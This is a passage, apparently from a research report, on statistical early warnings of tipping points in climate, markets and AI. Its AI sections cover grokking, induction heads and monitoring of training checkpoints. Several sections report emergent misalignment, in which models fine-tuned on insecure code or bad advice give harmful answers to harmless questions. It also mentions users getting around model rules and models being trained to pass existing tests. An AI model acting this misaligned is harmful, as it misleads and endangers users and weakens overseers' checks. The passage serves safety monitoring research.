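Gaps in the record can also mislead analysts. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) warn in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* that filling them by interpolation creates artificial autocorrelation. Inserting the midpoint between each pair of consecutive independent readings, for example, raises the autocorrelation from 0 to 0.67. If the later years have more gaps, interpolation would therefore make the system appear to be slowing down.

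Better instruments can have a similar effect. Measurement error weakens the link between one reading and the next, so replacing an old sensor with a more accurate one raises autocorrelation. The Global Tipping Points (2023) report suggests checking variance too, because a better sensor lowers it, whereas critical slowing down raises both variance and autocorrelation. The same check would apply to an AI test that grew from 200 questions to 2,000.

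The usual measure of a rise in the fourth step is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of windows:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. If the variances in five successive windows are 1.0, 1.3, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the later value is higher in nine of the ten pairs and lower in one, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Five independent values with no trend would give a τ at least that high about 4% of the time, in 5 of their 120 possible orders.

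Values from sliding windows are far from independent because the windows overlap. A record of 100 readings with a window of 50 gives 51 variances, but only the first and last windows share no readings. Boettiger and Hastings point out that the standard test for τ will find a significant trend in any large enough dataset, whether or not there is a real signal. One of their simulations of a stable system had a τ of 0.7 for autocorrelation.

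Analysts therefore compare the real τ with the values from surrogates, which are artificial series that resemble the real one but contain no loss of stability. They can simulate surrogates from the equation above with a constant k. They can also split the real series into waves of different lengths, shift each wave by a random amount and add them up again, which keeps the overall autocorrelation. Shuffling the readings destroys the autocorrelation, so almost any real series would appear to show a warning sign by comparison. As in the bootstrap for a break date, the p-value is the share of surrogates with a τ at least as high as the real one. An analyst who tries several windows and several ways of removing the trend has to repeat that search on every surrogate.

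### How well the signals have worked

In a 2009 review in *Nature*, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and co-authors synthesized the theory and argued that the same symptoms should appear in lakes, climates, brains and financial markets, because systems near a critical point behave alike whatever their details. They cited Dakos and colleagues, who had found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past. Scheffer and his co-authors also listed ways the signals could be missing or misleading.

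Two years later, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reported an experiment on a whole lake. Researchers added top predators over three years to destabilise the lake's food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing, though the change was already under way by then. The second lake helps to rule out causes such as weather, which would have affected both.

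Historical records rarely come with such a comparison, so we can't tell from them how often the method fails. Boettiger and Hastings estimated its error rates from three datasets: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and an Antarctic ice core covering the approach to a glaciation. They fitted two equations to each dataset, one for a stable system and one for a system approaching a saddle-node bifurcation. They generated 500 artificial series from each equation and checked how well rising variance separated the two groups. The table gives the share of approaching crashes that each method detected when it raised a false alarm for 5% of the stable series.

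| Dataset | Readings | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing the fitted equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

On the two real datasets, rising variance did no better than an alarm that went off at random 5% of the time. Catching 90% of the crashes in the ice-core simulations would have meant false alarms on 93% of the stable series. The last column shows that the ice-core data contained enough information for a warning, but the sliding window failed to use it. However, this test is a best case for the fitted equations, because the artificial series came from those same equations.

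A second paper from the same year, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), casts doubt on the successes. A prosecutor commits this fallacy by arguing that because few innocent people would match a description, a person who matches it is probably guilty. In a large city, several innocent people may match. Researchers make a similar mistake when they look for warning signals only in records that end in collapse, because some stable systems collapse by chance.

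Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a certain size, and kept all conditions constant so that no tipping point was approaching. In 266 runs, the population collapsed by chance. Many of these runs had a much stronger rise in variance or autocorrelation beforehand than runs chosen regardless of outcome. A population that falls to that size by chance does so through a quick series of losses, which raises both statistics in the final windows. Anyone who studied only the collapses would have counted these rises as successful warnings. The method that fits equations gave no false signals in the 266 runs, though Boettiger and Hastings don't claim that it is immune to them.

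Later work found both missed transitions and false alarms. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, built simple ecological models in which the usual signals don't appear before a collapse, because the slowing occurs in a combination of variables that the monitored variable hardly reflects. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals and never tip. In financial markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that variability rose before every crash it covers, but also rose strongly on seven occasions with no crash afterwards. It found no critical slowing down, so the rising variability must have had another cause.

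Ecologists have become more cautious as a result. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) put their conclusion in their title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. Hastings and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis that rarely detected thresholds in ecosystem data. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends treating the signals as a reason to investigate further and looking for supporting evidence from experiments or similar systems.

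### When conditions change too fast

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation assume that the system stays close to its stable state while that state slowly moves. Clarke and colleagues tested how slowly the state has to move. They divided the time the system takes to respond by the time over which outside conditions change, and simulated thousands of series for each value of this ratio. Variance and autocorrelation gave useful warnings only when the ratio was below about 0.1, and a poor choice of window lowered this limit to less than 0.01.

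For climate change over 50 years, Clarke and colleagues roughly estimate that the ratio is between 1 and 4 for the Amazon rainforest and between 20 and 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. If those estimates are right, the standard method should not work for either.

Measuring many places at once worked better. If patches of forest respond independently, the variance between them on a single day shows how stable the forest is, without a long record or a sliding window. These spatial signals retained some predictive skill up to a ratio of about 1. They failed when the whole system moved together, because patches that rise and fall together give no more information than a single patch.

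In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) pushed a simple system steadily past its critical value 10,000 times, with different noise each time. Averaged over all the runs, autocorrelation rose towards 1 and variance grew sharply, but only long after the system had passed the critical value. Real observers have only one run, and when Lohmann analysed each run separately in a sliding window, the rise was far smaller. It was smaller still when he estimated the trend from the data instead of subtracting the known one.

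Such a late warning can still be useful, since a system may take a long time to collapse after its stable state has disappeared. But people who take it to mean that the threshold is still ahead would misjudge how much time they have.

Lohmann also points out that early warning signals are attractive because they don't require a detailed model of the system, but researchers need such a model to interpret them. Rising variance has many causes, and even real critical slowing down does not show whether a major collapse or a minor rearrangement comes next.

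### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The best-known attempt to predict when a tipping point will occur concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Salty water sinks more easily, which keeps the circulation going. Fresh water from melting ice could weaken this feedback until the circulation stops. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has judged a full collapse unlikely this century.

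*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimates that the circulation will lose stability around the middle of the century, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095. Direct measurements of the circulation cover only a few decades, so the paper uses sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a substitute. The variance and autocorrelation of these temperatures both increased significantly. The paper then assumes that the circulation is approaching a saddle-node bifurcation at a steady pace and extrapolates to the point where stability would vanish.

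A hypothetical example shows how sensitive estimated tipping dates are. Near a saddle-node bifurcation, the recovery rate k equals 2√m, where m is the remaining margin, so if m shrinks steadily, k² falls linearly. Suppose k was 1.0 in the year 1900 and is estimated at 0.8 for the year 2000.

| Recovery rate in 2000 | Assumption | Date when k reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | k² falls steadily | 2096 |
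| 0.8 | k² falls steadily | 2178 |
| 0.9 | k² falls steadily | 2426 |
| 0.8 | k falls steadily | 2400 |

A measurement error of 0.1 shifts the estimated date by 100 to 250 years. The last row uses the same data as the second but a different assumption about how the system approaches the transition. Lohmann notes that this assumption is realistic, because in several simple models the circulation loses stability through another kind of bifurcation, before which k itself falls linearly.

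Maya Ben-Yami and co-authors replied in 2024 in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They objected to extrapolating the past trend, using one temperature series to represent the whole circulation, and how the temperature datasets handle missing observations. Ships took far fewer measurements in the nineteenth century than later, so the noise in the record changes over time for reasons unrelated to the ocean. When the researchers varied the data and assumptions, the estimated tipping date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

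Research on climate models supports the critics on timing. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The temperature record is less than a third as long. Clarke and colleagues put the ratio of this circulation's response time to the timescale of climate change at 0.3 to 6, above their limit of 0.1. Lohmann adds that in several models the strength of the circulation shows no warning signal before it collapses, so even a good proxy for its strength may be the wrong thing to monitor.

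Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in a complex climate model and found that the classical signals depended on which part of the simulation they analysed. They propose tracking the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, which is directly linked to the salt feedback and may be a better indicator. In their simulation this quantity reached a minimum before the collapse, and reconstructions of the present ocean suggest that the real circulation is heading the same way. They agree with Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen on the direction of change, and their evidence doesn't depend on variance in a temperature record. The case for a collapse by mid-century, which does depend on that variance, is weak.

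### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

A machine-learning classifier can use more than variance and autocorrelation, including subtle patterns that an analyst would not think to look for. In an influential 2021 paper, Thomas Bury and co-authors generated a large number of random equations, drove some towards a bifurcation and held others steady, and trained a neural network to tell the resulting time series apart. Given a new series, the network estimates the probability that a bifurcation is approaching and the probability of each type.

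Simulations provide unlimited training examples, a great advantage in a field with few recorded collapses, but success on simulated data does not show that a method works on real data. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that such methods detect tipping points in artificial data, but that researchers have rarely tested them on real data. A network trained only on steady drift and simple noise cannot be expected to recognise a series in which the instruments changed halfway through. It will still divide its probabilities among its categories even if none of them fits the real system.

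The probabilities also reflect how common tipping was in the training set. Suppose half of the training series tipped and a well-calibrated network gives a new series an 80% chance of tipping. Series like this one are then four times as common among tipping systems as among stable ones. If only 2% of the systems monitored in practice are close to tipping, the odds of tipping are 4 × 2 to 98, a probability of about 8%. Developers can correct for this if they know the real share, but nobody knows it for ice sheets, economies or AI systems.

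### Electric cars, the nearest technological case

Some researchers use the same statistics to look for welcome transitions. The chapter on positive change in Global Tipping Points (2023) uses electric cars as its example. More sales make the cars cheaper and better, which leads to more sales, so there is good reason to expect a self-reinforcing switch. The market dominated by petrol cars should become less stable before the switch.

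The chapter suggests measuring this either by timing how fast the market returns to normal after a known shock, such as a policy change, or by tracking autocorrelation over a longer period.

Chris Boulton, Joshua Buxton and Timothy Lenton looked for warning signs in the daily share of advert views that went to electric cars on a British car-sales website between 2018 and 2023. The share jumped after events such as sudden rises in fuel prices and then fell back. Over the years it took longer to fall back, and its variance and autocorrelation rose, as the theory predicts.

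The website provided a long daily record with several shocks of known date, which most social data lacks. But the share grew throughout, which alone can produce part of the result. If its daily fluctuations are always a tenth of its level, variance rises ninefold when the share goes from 2% to 6%, however stable the market is. Taking logarithms removes this effect. The slower return after shocks is harder to explain away, but the shocks differed, and drivers who expect high fuel prices to last have reason to keep looking at electric cars.

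### Which AI data could qualify

The Global Tipping Points report sets out several conditions for using these signals. There must be independent evidence that the system can tip. The record must be complete and long enough to cover the system's timescale. Outside conditions must change slowly, and the noise should keep the same character throughout.

Capability indices meet almost none of the conditions for detecting these warning signs. The ECI table of September 2026 has 18 record-setting models at irregular intervals over 39 months, and their scores keep rising. More fundamentally, capability has no stable state to return to, because developers build each model on the last. An indicator that keeps every gain always has an autocorrelation close to 1, which would look like a permanent warning.

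The record would be too short even if capability did have a stable state. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n readings is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). To detect a difference in autocorrelation between an early stretch of data and a later one with 80% power at the 5% level, an analyst therefore needs the following number of readings in each stretch.

| Fall in recovery rate | Rise in autocorrelation | Share of margin already lost | Readings needed in each stretch |
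|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.2 | 0.37 to 0.82 | 96% | about 50 |
| 1 to 0.7 | 0.37 to 0.50 | 51% | about 770 |

A hundred readings are enough to detect a system only once it has lost almost all of its margin. Raising an alarm at the halfway point takes about 1,500 readings, or just over four years of daily data.

Data from AI systems in everyday use comes closer to meeting the conditions. Companies can measure daily how often a model breaks a safety rule, how often people override its decisions, and how much work they hand to it. Some of these measures also return to their usual level after a disturbance. For example, when users discover a new way around a model's rules, the failure rate jumps, then falls as the company blocks it. If recovery takes a week and conditions drift over two years, the ratio of the two times is about 0.01, well within the limit that Clarke and colleagues found.

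Companies replace their models every few months, and each replacement can change both the level and the noise of such a series, so the analyst would have to treat each model separately or keep an old one running for comparison. The variance from random counting error also rises with the failure rate. It doubles if the rate among 10,000 conversations a day goes from 1% to 2%. To detect changes that come from the users, the analyst can calculate the same statistics for the number and mix of requests, as the Global Tipping Points report suggests doing for rainfall when studying a forest.

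Usage also follows a weekly rhythm, which a standard analysis could mistake for slow fluctuation. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, studied a simulated system that jumps back and forth between two states in a regular cycle until the jumps stop. They calculated each indicator once per cycle and tracked how it changed. The timing of the jump within the cycle gave the best warning, ahead of variance and autocorrelation. For AI usage, the simplest equivalent is to remove the normal weekday pattern and calculate one variance per week.

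Comparing many patches of forest on the same day avoids the need for a long record. Comparing companies or countries this way may not work if most of them use the same few models, because one faulty update affects them all at once. They then resemble the strongly connected systems in which Clarke and colleagues found that spatial signals fail.

Unlike climate scientists, a company can also disturb the system on purpose. Every month, a test team could try a fresh set of tricks for getting around a model's rules and measure how long the company takes to block half of them. If k is the recovery rate per week, that time is ln(2)/k, so a fall in k from 1 to 0.2 lengthens it from about five days to three and a half weeks. A handful of these tests would reveal the change, whereas detecting it from natural fluctuations might take months. Slower repairs would be a problem in any case, but they would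 point to a tipping point only if there were also evidence of feedback, such as a growing backlog of unblocked tricks helping users find new ones faster.

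## Locating sudden changes during training and with scale

An analyst who studies a capability index has only one history to work with, of a few dozen models at most. Training is much easier to study because researchers can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every few steps. They can also repeat the run with different random starting values or change one condition at a time. The most direct test for a tipping point is to undo a change and see whether the network changes back.

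Researchers have used these advantages to determine when several sudden changes began. In the best-studied case, the network had been changing gradually for thousands of training steps before its test score jumped, but they worked out what to measure only after the jump.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, in which the numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network trained on half of the table and was tested on the other half.

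1. Within 1,000 training steps, accuracy on the training half was close to 100%.
2. Until about step 100,000, accuracy on the test half showed very little improvement.
3. It then rose, and was close to 100% after nearly a million steps.

Someone who watched only the training accuracy would have concluded that learning was over by step 1,000. However, the later rise can look more abrupt than it is, because a logarithmic axis from 1 to a million steps compresses the stretch from 100,000 to a million into a sixth of its width, when that stretch would fill nine tenths of a linear axis.

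The time of onset also depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, Power and colleagues trained the network on 25–30% of the table and found that each percentage point of data they removed lengthened the typical time to learn the rule by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by five to eight. A researcher who trains for a fixed number of steps could easily stop too soon and conclude that the network can't learn the rule.

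Grokking is less dramatic outside such puzzles. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for images of handwritten digits, film reviews and molecular data, but the effect was relatively weak and needed a slightly non-standard set-up.

### Gradual change before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network that had grokked does its sums. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 = 37. The network had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer c with a sum of waves. Leaving out the weight on each wave, the score is

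score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the two numbers and the sum runs over five values of k, the key frequencies. At the right answer all five cosines equal 1, and at other answers they partly cancel. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly. This is strong evidence that they had found the method the network really uses.

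They then calculated two measures for the earlier checkpoints. Both use the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability.

- The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the wave method becomes good enough to work alone.
- The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are missing. It rises as the network relies less on memory and more on the waves.

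| Phase | Epochs (passes through the data) | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network developed the wave method over 8,000 epochs in which its test results hardly changed. The results jumped afterwards, while weight decay, a standard setting that constantly shrinks a network's weights, was removing the memorised answers.

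Nobody could have used these two measures as a warning during that run, because calculating them requires the key frequencies of the finished network. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as typical of such progress measures. The sum of the squared weights is a cruder measure that can be calculated without those frequencies. It fell smoothly during circuit formation, but a falling sum does not show what a network is learning. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no way to predict when the jump will come.

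A theory of why grokking happens could help predict it. The review describes one by Vikrant Varma and co-authors, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one and weight decay favours whichever achieves more with smaller weights. They used the theory to predict a new effect, "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples. Experiments confirmed the prediction, and this is better evidence for the theory than a good fit to old checkpoints would be.

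### Induction heads

Language models go through a similar change early in training, when they form induction heads. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Marta Kowalczyk once, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Kowalczyk" the next time "Marta" appears.

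Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much each one benefited from earlier text:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

A token is a word or part of a word. If the loss is 2.6 late in the text and 3.0 early on, the score is −0.4, so the model typically gives the right token about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as much probability late in the text as early on. In every model with more than one layer, most of this improvement appeared during a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss had a visible bump.

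Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads contribute to in-context learning. When they altered the network's design in a way that shifted when induction heads formed, the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. When they disabled the heads in small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. For large models, their evidence is mostly correlational, and they say it suggests but does not prove that induction heads play a main role.

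Checkpoints can also show one mechanism replacing another. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a two-layer network in which a sudden fall in loss coincided with the formation of induction heads in the second layer. At earlier checkpoints, the first-layer heads helped reduce the loss. In the final network, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

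In very simple settings, researchers can calculate how the timing of a sudden change depends on the task. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a modified transformer on a minimal task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling a long input roughly quadruples that time. Nobody has shown that this rule can usefully predict when an induction head will emerge in a full-size language model.

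### Comparing the outputs of neighbouring checkpoints

Restricted loss and the in-context learning score each track one known ability. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, propose a more general detector. It measures how much the probabilities of a model's possible replies change from one checkpoint to the next. For two neighbouring checkpoints, the version they use most works out as

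D = ½ Σ (p − q)² / (p + q)

where p is the probability of a reply at the earlier checkpoint, q is its probability at the later one, and the sum covers all possible replies. D is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two checkpoints never give the same reply. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and at the next checkpoint these are 40%, 50% and 10%. Then D is ½ × (0.09/1.1 + 0.09/0.7 + 0), or about 0.11. Real models have far too many possible replies to list, so Arnold and colleagues estimate D from a sample.

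They first tested the method on a change they expected, by asking a version of Mistral 7B whether a number was larger than 42 and comparing the replies as the number varied. D peaked at around 42. But when the prompt was only a number, the Pythia family of models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because these models represent numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 upwards as two. Like a test for a trend break, the detector finds changes regardless of their cause.

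Arnold and colleagues then applied it to saved copies of Pythia models, 1,000 training steps apart. The outputs changed fastest at the start of training. On short prompts, there were further peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, but these turned out to be single odd checkpoints. The model's replies changed sharply and then returned almost to what they had been. Comparing the checkpoints on either side of a peak reveals this:

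| Pair of checkpoints | Lasting change | One odd checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Before and at the peak | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| At the peak and after | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Before and after | 0.30 | 0.02 |

(The numbers are invented for illustration.) Averaging several checkpoints on each side also suppresses such outliers. With six on each side, one peak remained near step 80,000, about when the weights in one layer changed quickly. Arnold and colleagues think the two may be linked. However, a monitor that averages this way has to wait for six more checkpoints, or 6,000 steps, before it can fully assess a change.

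### Emergent misalignment

The most studied safety example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. If this change is sudden and has a sign inside the model, developers could watch for that sign and stop training in time.

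Edward Turner and co-authors reported such a sign later that year. They trained only an add-on to the model, small enough that they could follow the direction of its weights from step to step. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the finding as a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes, and they repeated the measurement. At each step, the measure is the cosine of the angle between the line back to the add-on's weights five steps earlier and the line forward to its weights five steps later. It is −1 if the weights are moving straight ahead, 0 if they turn at a right angle and 1 if they reverse.

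Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. At every 25th checkpoint, they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another AI model rate them. They found a sudden internal turn near step 200 of about 700, but it didn't coincide with the change in the model's answers, whereas the two had coincided in Turner's experiment. No such turn appeared when they later trained on the same bad advice again. The turn is therefore not yet a dependable warning.

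In a related study, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) split the change in behaviour into parts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that they found alignment made up only about 3% of the total change and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. This is a problem for general detectors such as D. Their signal could peak before the misalignment, but most of it would reflect style, which harmless fine-tuning also changes.

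Other results suggest that the change is often gradual. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment with training loss for several models and datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the logarithm of the loss fell. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so the rise in misalignment could look sudden when plotted against training steps, even though it followed the loss smoothly.

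Scoring answers against a cutoff can make a change look more sudden. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. If the average falls steadily from 75 to 60, 45 and 30, the share of answers below 30 rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16% and 50%.

Rao and colleagues also ran something close to a test for hysteresis, training a model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The dataset largely explained the apparent dependence on training history. Initially, about 40 good examples were enough to realign the model, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected it. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After matching the lengths, Rao and colleagues could misalign the model again.

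### When misalignment appears in larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how aligned the copies were when completing 240 unfinished sentences. They ran the experiment twice, with different random seeds. Two models became significantly misaligned in both runs, three in only one, and the other seven in neither.

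The table shows the last checkpoint before significant misalignment in runs of about 40 steps, for the three largest instruction-trained models affected.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Share of coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |

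In all seven affected runs, the models had learned most of the task (93% on average) before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid this misalignment by stopping training early. This method doesn't require any knowledge of the model's internals.

Their dates are weaker evidence that the onset was sudden. A checkpoint counts as safe if its misalignment is not statistically significant, so the date depends on the test's power as well as on the model. Suppose misalignment grows by 0.1 points at every step. A test that can detect 0.8 points would date the onset to step 8. With four times as many answers, the test could detect 0.4 points and would date it to step 4. In one DeepSeek run, the decline after step 8 looks sharp, but each run has only about eight checkpoints, too few to show how sharp it was.

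### Predicting an onset before building the larger model

Checkpoints can show when a sudden change began, but only in a model that already exists. Developers also want to know what a larger model will be able to do before they pay to train it.

One approach is to test small models with many more attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, but 10,000 attempts will produce about ten successes. If somewhat larger models then succeed 1% and 10% of the time, the trend is clear long before an ordinary test would show much.

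This works only if the ability grows smoothly, and some abilities seem not to. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer on two standard tests, and still found an onset in both. They describe such an onset with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and A is how fast the score improves after that. Models of different sizes but equal loss got similar scores, so L is a better scale here than the number of parameters. But every model scores B while L is above E, so a series of models that are all guessing shows only that E is below their losses.

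Snell and colleagues got round this by fine-tuning the small models on the task. A fine-tuned model shows the ability at a higher loss, that is, while it is still weaker overall, and more fine-tuning data increases the shift. They describe the shift as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C come from fitting the data. For example, suppose that the ability appears at a loss of 2.05 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and at 1.93 after fine-tuning on 100. If α is 1, each tenfold cut in data lowers E by 0.12. A model that gets no fine-tuning and sees only five examples in its prompt should then show the ability at a loss of about 1.77.

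To test the method, Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared its predictions with the losses of models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out more and more of the later checkpoints to see how far ahead they could predict.

| Task | Furthest successful prediction, in training compute | Warning time if compute grows fourfold a year |
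|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

These ranges are somewhat generous. They are measured from the earliest successful prediction, although on GSM8K a later prediction using more data narrowly failed. The tolerance of 0.1 is also wide. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues equate a 0.15 improvement in loss with going from 70 to 325 billion parameters. On that scale, an error of 0.1 is roughly a factor of 2.8 in model size. Most errors were smaller than 0.1, but a prediction that barely passed could be far from the right model size.

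Snell and colleagues came closest to a forecast for large models in their experiment with Meta's LLaMA 2. All three sizes of the model, up to 70 billion parameters, solved less than 0.2% of a set of difficult programming problems. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, and later Llama models don't settle it, because a fair test needs a larger model trained on the same data.

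Scores are much easier to predict once an ability has appeared. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted a model's scores in this case from models with a thousandth of its compute.

### How random seeds can create a jump

Researchers can repeat small training runs many times, but a company usually trains its largest model once. That matters if the outcome depends on chance, as it did for the small models that Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained.

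Suppose a network scores 95% if it learns a task and 5% if it doesn't, and its chance of learning the task rises steadily with size.

| Model size | Chance of learning the task | Average score over many seeds | Scores from one seed at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 8 | 70% | 68% | 95% |
| 16 | 90% | 86% | 95% |

Nothing special happens between sizes 4 and 8, although the last column seems to show a threshold there. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance of a single clean jump somewhere in the series. A second researcher using different seeds would probably also find a jump, but often at another size.

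Repeating the runs solves the problem, but it takes many runs. With 20 runs at a size where the true chance is 50%, the standard error of the estimated chance is still 11 percentage points. Schreiber and Goldstein's two seeds are enough to show that outcomes vary, but not to estimate how often a model becomes misaligned. The three models that became misaligned with only one seed may not differ much between seeds. If the effect is moderate and the test has 50% power, exactly one of two runs will show a significant effect half the time.

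Averaging across runs can also hide sudden changes. If one run jumps at step 12 and another at step 24, their average rises in two smaller steps. The average of many such runs is a smooth curve, even though each run jumps. It is best to plot every run as well as the average.

### What carries over to frontier models

Even with the largest models, a developer can save frequent checkpoints, test each one with the same questions, and repeat the test around any apparent jump. Early stopping also worked on models of several hundred billion parameters. Outsiders can do much less. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, had no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they could only vary the learning rate and look at the finished model.

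Results from small models do not reliably predict how large ones will behave. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, only models above 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds, so a trial on small models could easily have missed the problem. Rao and colleagues produced misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on financial advice. The size at which a behaviour appears therefore depends on the training data, and a threshold found with one dataset may not hold for another.

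The internal measures are the hardest to apply to frontier models, which have many overlapping mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand even one small network trained on one task. Predictions from pretraining loss can miss abilities that models gain in later training, such as practice on problems with checkable answers, because the original pretraining loss doesn't change. Much of a current model's skill comes from this later training. Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on a single task will reveal abilities that combine many skills, such as those AI agents need.

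Nearly all of these methods also require choosing beforehand which ability to watch. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and the progress measures require a known mechanism. Measuring the distance between outputs requires only prompts, but it can't detect a change that those prompts don't bring out. For example, Rao and colleagues found that StrongReject, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, showed no strong sign of misalignment in models that were giving harmful answers to harmless questions. A team that relied on that test would have missed the change, but if it had kept its checkpoints, it could later test them with better questions to find out when the change began.

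## Tracking failure rates, rare events and incidents

Once people use a model every day, the most direct safety indicator is how often it does something it shouldn't. Failure rates and incident counts behave differently from a capability index. Serious failures are rare, so most tests find few or none, and the noise depends on the rate itself. If a model fails with probability p, the share of failures in n independent trials has a standard error of

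SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true failure rate is 2%, the rate measured over 1,000 trials has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. If the true rate is 0.02%, about four in five such tests would have no failures, and the measured rate in the rest would be at least five times the true rate.

Tests also tend to change with the models. Testers write new tests after each new kind of failure, and developers train their models to pass existing tests.

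### What zero failures show

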